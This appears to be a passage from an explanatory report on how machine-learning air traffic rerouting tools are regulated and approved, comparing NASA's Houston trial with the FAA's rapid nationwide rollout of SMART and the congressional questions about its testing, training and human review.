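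In November 2025 EASA made its first regulatory proposal on AI, which would turn this approach into detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. The proposal covered Levels 1 and 2, and a second one was to apply the specifications to particular parts of aviation. The second proposal matters most for rerouting tools because it would determine which air traffic systems have to meet the specifications.

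The EU AI Act leaves most of civil aviation to aviation law. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of road traffic but not air traffic. The Act instead amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules on AI safety components, including those in air traffic management. These include requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

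Whether these requirements ever apply to a rerouting tool depends partly on the meaning of "safety component", which the Act defines to include a component whose failure endangers people's health or safety. If a tool could overload a sector or send a flight towards a storm, it would be incomplete for its developer to say that failure only causes delay. The Commission or EASA would then have to decide how indirect a danger can be and still count.

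### A shared technical standard

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, began work in 2019 on a joint process for developing aviation products that use machine learning. SAE calls the document ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Regulators often accept such standards as one way to meet their requirements, so each developer doesn't have to invent and defend its own method.

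Existing software standards require developers to trace each line of code to a requirement. This does not work well for a learned model, because nobody wrote a requirement for each of the thousands of thresholds in its decision trees. The joint standard therefore adds steps for managing the data, training the model and checking that the finished software behaves like the model the developers tested. It mainly covers models that stay fixed after training.

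The standard covers safety-related products on aircraft and on the ground. The amount of work it requires depends on a prior safety assessment. If that assessment concludes that a wrong reroute can only cause delay, the developer will have little to do, so the standard cannot correct an assessment that overlooked a hazard.

### The approval in Houston

NASA's Houston trial is a well-documented example of the US process applied to a machine-learning rerouting tool. At a meeting on 21 August 2024, 45 people, including staff from NASA, the FAA, its Houston facilities and five airlines, agreed on what the tool had to do, how staff would use it and when the trial would start. According to NASA, the meeting followed nearly 12 months of shadow evaluation and discussion.

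The FAA's safety panel met in Houston on 11 September. It examined the tool and the proposed ways of using it, found no significant risk, and approved operational use on 15 October.

This approval is meaningful because the panel could draw on months of live data and on local traffic managers' concerns. But the approval covered only one area, and NASA's account does not list the hazards the panel considered, so it is unclear whether the panel examined the risk of crews misloading a late route or of several reroutes filling the same sector.

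United gave its approval on 9 January 2025, nearly three months after the FAA. NASA helped the airline with its internal safety risk assessment and trained 41 air traffic coordinators and managers over several days. NASA's engineers knew the tool best, so their help would have been useful for finding its faults, but it also made the assessment less independent of the developer. NASA does not mention training dispatchers, who have to check the fuel and the weather before accepting a reroute.

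### SMART's contract and launch

SMART started as a project that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, led personally, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence competed for it. Air Space Intelligence claimed that its Flyways software already managed more than 40% of US air traffic, Flying Magazine reported. This presumably means that airlines planned those flights with Flyways, since the company does not control aircraft.

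The FAA announced on 22 June 2026 that Air Space Intelligence had won a contract worth $875 million over 12 years, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. The contract covers two connected systems, which the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes, so the $875 million is not the price of SMART alone. Flow Management Data and Services will become the Command Center's main system for balancing demand with capacity. SMART is an addition to it that coordinates schedules and routes before aircraft depart.

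The same announcement says the main system will also use predictions to reroute flights around severe weather. A safety assessment limited to SMART might not cover that rerouting, even though it involves the same hazards of storms, fuel and crowded sectors.

SMART went into limited use on 21 September, 91 days after the contract announcement. The software had existed in some form for longer, because the company already sold Flyways and had been competing for the project before June. But airline software like Flyways handles only one airline's flights, so its results would not show how well SMART predicts the combined effect of reroutes for competing airlines across the whole system.

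Before the FAA awarded the contract, one of its officials said the first demonstration would focus on airspace at 24,000 feet and above (Daleo, *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*). At launch, the FAA described the scope as flights at three Washington-area airports (Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington). These descriptions would both be true if the system rerouted those airports' flights only in high-altitude airspace.

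### What is public about the models

The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a two-page fact sheet, calls SMART a cloud-based planning layer that works alongside existing systems. SMART analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity, airspace conditions and operational constraints. It predicts traffic flows and updates its recommendations during the day. The FAA says SMART combines about 200 data streams, including controller staffing.

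The number of data streams is a poor measure of accuracy. More data can help, but each stream can stop, arrive late or change format. If each of 200 streams worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently, at least one would be down about 18% of the time (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). It is more important to know which streams a recommendation depends on and whether staff can see that one of them has failed.

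The fact sheet does not name the types of model, describe their training data or give an error rate. Readers therefore cannot tell from it whether SMART resembles CDDR, in which learned models feed a rule-based scheduler, or uses a learned model to produce the recommendations directly.

SMART's forecasts also cover very different periods. FAA statements mention planning days, weeks and months ahead, while the first operations focused on same-day delays, according to the summary of Daleo (2026), *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*. A forecast for next month can use published schedules and typical weather, but not the position of a particular storm. Good results for one period would not show that forecasts for other periods are accurate.

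*Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reported that 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee raised the possibility in October that SMART could "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination usually refers to language models producing plausible but false statements. The FAA's fact sheet does not say that SMART contains a language model. A model that only predicts traffic can be badly wrong, but it does not invent a restriction or misquote a clearance. The concern would be justified if SMART uses a language model to summarize restrictions for staff.

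Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers remain in charge, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. The label may mean that the models are narrow and predictable, but even a simple model can give bad advice if its inputs are wrong.

### Who reviews a recommendation

Specialists at the SMART center in Washington study the system's data and send scheduling recommendations to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, and local managers decide whether to act on them. Ryan and Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, both describe this process.

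It gives people several chances to stop a bad recommendation. SMART can also work further ahead than CDDR, whose reroutes often come in the last half-hour before pushback. A dispatcher who hears about a new route three hours before departure has time to recalculate the fuel, and the crew can load the right route from the start.

But the reviews are not fully independent. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of bad recommendations. If their mistakes were unrelated, one bad recommendation in 125 would get through. But if all three use the same display and it omits a restriction, the second and third may miss whatever the first missed, and in the worst case one in five would get through. A local manager who knows about a restriction missing from the data therefore adds more protection than another reviewer using the same display.

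The published chain also leaves out the airline. The dispatcher and captain still share responsibility for the flight, so they must agree to any change of route. According to the fact sheet, SMART's shared picture helps the FAA and airlines agree on routes and departure times. The fact sheet does not explain how an airline can refuse a proposed route or time, or whether the airline is told that the proposal came from SMART.

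It is also unclear whether controllers and traffic managers can still override a recommendation after a facility's managers accept it, and whether the FAA records when they do. Lawmakers have asked about both. Without such records, the FAA could not measure how often its staff catch bad recommendations.

### The first 180 reroutes

On 10 November the FAA reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since its launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. SMART averaged about 3.6 reroutes a day, compared with about four a month for CDDR at Dallas. These averages imply a total saving of 30 hours and a little under 14,400 gallons.

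The fuel figure is plausible. Very roughly, a Boeing 737 burns four gallons a minute while taxiing and 13 in cruise. A flight that saved about four and a half minutes in the air and five and a half on the ground would save around 80 gallons. Other mixes of aircraft and routes could produce the same average, so this calculation does not confirm the figure.

As with CDDR, nobody can observe how long each flight would have taken on its original route, and neither Ryan nor Pope reports how the FAA estimated it. The agency also did not say how many recommendations SMART's specialists made, or how many the facilities declined. SMART's advice suited the facilities well if they accepted 180 out of 200 recommendations, but if they accepted 180 out of 2,000, they spent time reviewing advice that was mostly of no use to them.

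The figures don't include safety outcomes. Even if none of the 180 reroutes involved a particular kind of harm, that harm could still occur in as many as one reroute in 60. If SMART eventually produced 3.6 reroutes a day in each of the country's 22 en route centres, or about 79 in total, a harm at that rate would occur more than once a day. The early record is therefore some evidence against very common failures, but little evidence against rarer ones.

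### National use after 50 days

On the same day, 50 days after the launch, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 centres. According to the lawmakers who wrote to the FAA in October, the plan was to evaluate SMART for 90 days before using it nationwide. Counting from 21 September, that period would have ended on 20 December, so the extension came 40 days early.

The FAA may have changed the plan or started counting before the public launch, or it may regard the extension as a larger-scale continuation of the evaluation. Daleo's September article mentions a gradual expansion by 2027, which also suggests that the FAA moved faster than planned.

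SMART's path to national use differs from CDDR's path in Houston:

| | CDDR in Houston | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Before live use | Nearly 12 months of shadow evaluation and discussion | 91 days between the contract announcement and launch; length of any shadow testing not stated |
| Safety panel | September 2024; no significant risk found | The FAA has not announced a result |
| Training | 41 United coordinators and managers | The FAA said in October that training was continuing |
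| Controllers' union | NASA demonstrated the tool to its Houston representative in May 2024, according to *DIP Spotlights #4* | Says it was not involved |
| Growth | One metropolitan area | Three airports, then all 22 centres after 50 days |

The comparison is not entirely fair to the FAA. NASA was running a research project and had little reason to hurry. SMART's earlier recommendations may also be safer than CDDR's late ones, and a planning tool can reduce risk by keeping sectors below their limits.

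The September launch was also limited, as a cautious introduction should be, but the extension is harder to justify from the published evidence. That evidence covers one region for fifty days in early autumn, so it does not show how the predictions perform in winter storms, in the summer thunderstorm season, or in places such as Denver and Miami. National use would be reasonable if the FAA had tested SMART on past storms across the country and run it in shadow mode at each centre. If it did so, publishing the results would answer much of the criticism.

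### The dispute over testing and training

Congressman Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, was an early sceptic. He said on 2 October that a good conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). A week later he joined other lawmakers in asking the FAA to pause SMART.

The 9 October letter had 25 signatories, according to Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System*. They said they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and knew of no effort to train safety staff. Their questions closely match the approval process described above:

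- Did the FAA make a formal in-service decision, which declares that a system is ready for operational use?
- Did it complete and sign an SRM document?
- Did it skip or shorten any safety or purchasing steps to meet the launch date?
- How well do the models work in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage?
- What would count as success in the 90-day evaluation?

The lawmakers also said several sources told them that front-line staff learned of the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. If so, those staff had little time to learn when to distrust the tool. But the letter does not identify the sources, and the specialists who use SMART directly may have had more notice than the controllers who only see the resulting traffic.

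Some of the concerns apply more to tools for controllers than to tools for planners. Shepardson (2026), in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, quotes Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as saying that air traffic control "leaves zero margin for error". Traffic planning has a margin, because controllers and crews can correct many poor plans. For planning tools, it matters more how much of that margin a bad recommendation uses up on a busy day.

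According to Airways Magazine, the FAA told a newspaper by email that it was continuing to test SMART, train employees and assess the programme, and described the chain of human review. This partly answers the question about training and confirms that testing was still under way three weeks after live use began. Testing can reasonably continue after a launch, but the FAA did not say in its response what it had completed beforehand.

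#### The union and the airlines

The controllers' union said it was not involved in SMART, which means the FAA lacked one source of information about how controllers actually work. The union did not claim in that statement that the system is unsafe.

The airlines' trade association, Airlines for America, was more positive. When the FAA awarded the contract, the association's chief executive, Chris Sununu, said airlines were working closely with the agency and SMART would maintain their standard of safety. At the launch, the group called SMART one of the FAA's boldest initiatives in decades, but said it was "just in the initial stages", according to NPR.

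The October letter, however, cites airline officials who thought SMART was not ready to transform flight operations immediately. An airline can support the project and still doubt its schedule. Airlines also stand to gain from shorter delays, so their support is better evidence that they expect savings than that the tool is safe.

Bedford defended SMART as "transformational" and argued that better tools would lead to better decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*. That is a good argument for developing such a system, but the tests would need to show whether SMART is already better than the tools staff had before.

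On 13 October the House committee's Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to review SMART and the FAA's plan for introducing it. An outside review could examine internal safety records that the public cannot see, but it would not by itself have stopped the extension four weeks later. Ryan and Pope both noted that the FAA's announcement of the extension did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

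### After the November ground stop

On 13 November, three days after the extension, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop departures nationwide for nearly five hours. The resulting cancellations affected an estimated 1.5 million passengers, according to The Jerusalem Post.

*Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The timing alone is weak evidence of a connection, and the FAA had a similar telecommunications failure on the day SMART launched in Washington. Keeping SMART separate also means a fault in its software should not freeze a controller's radar display.

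Despite the separation, people can still cause harm by acting on a bad recommendation. The separation also does not address how planners would work if SMART itself failed.

Twenty-four House Democrats led by Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, wrote to the FAA again on 24 November. They said they had still received no substantive proof that the FAA had validated SMART before extending it. They asked what data the agency had used and what backups would keep air traffic control reliable if SMART had problems. They also pointed to reports that the agency may have retaliated against staff who had questioned how fast it was introducing SMART.

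Those reports remain allegations. If they are true, the damage would go beyond the employees concerned, because SRM relies on staff who know the operation to tell a panel what could go wrong.

The lawmakers asked for answers by 30 November. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly. As of early December, no reply or signed SRM document for SMART appears to be public. The FAA may have replied privately or completed a safety assessment without releasing it. NASA's account of Houston gives the panel's conclusion and the dates of its meeting and approval, but the FAA has not announced these details for SMART.
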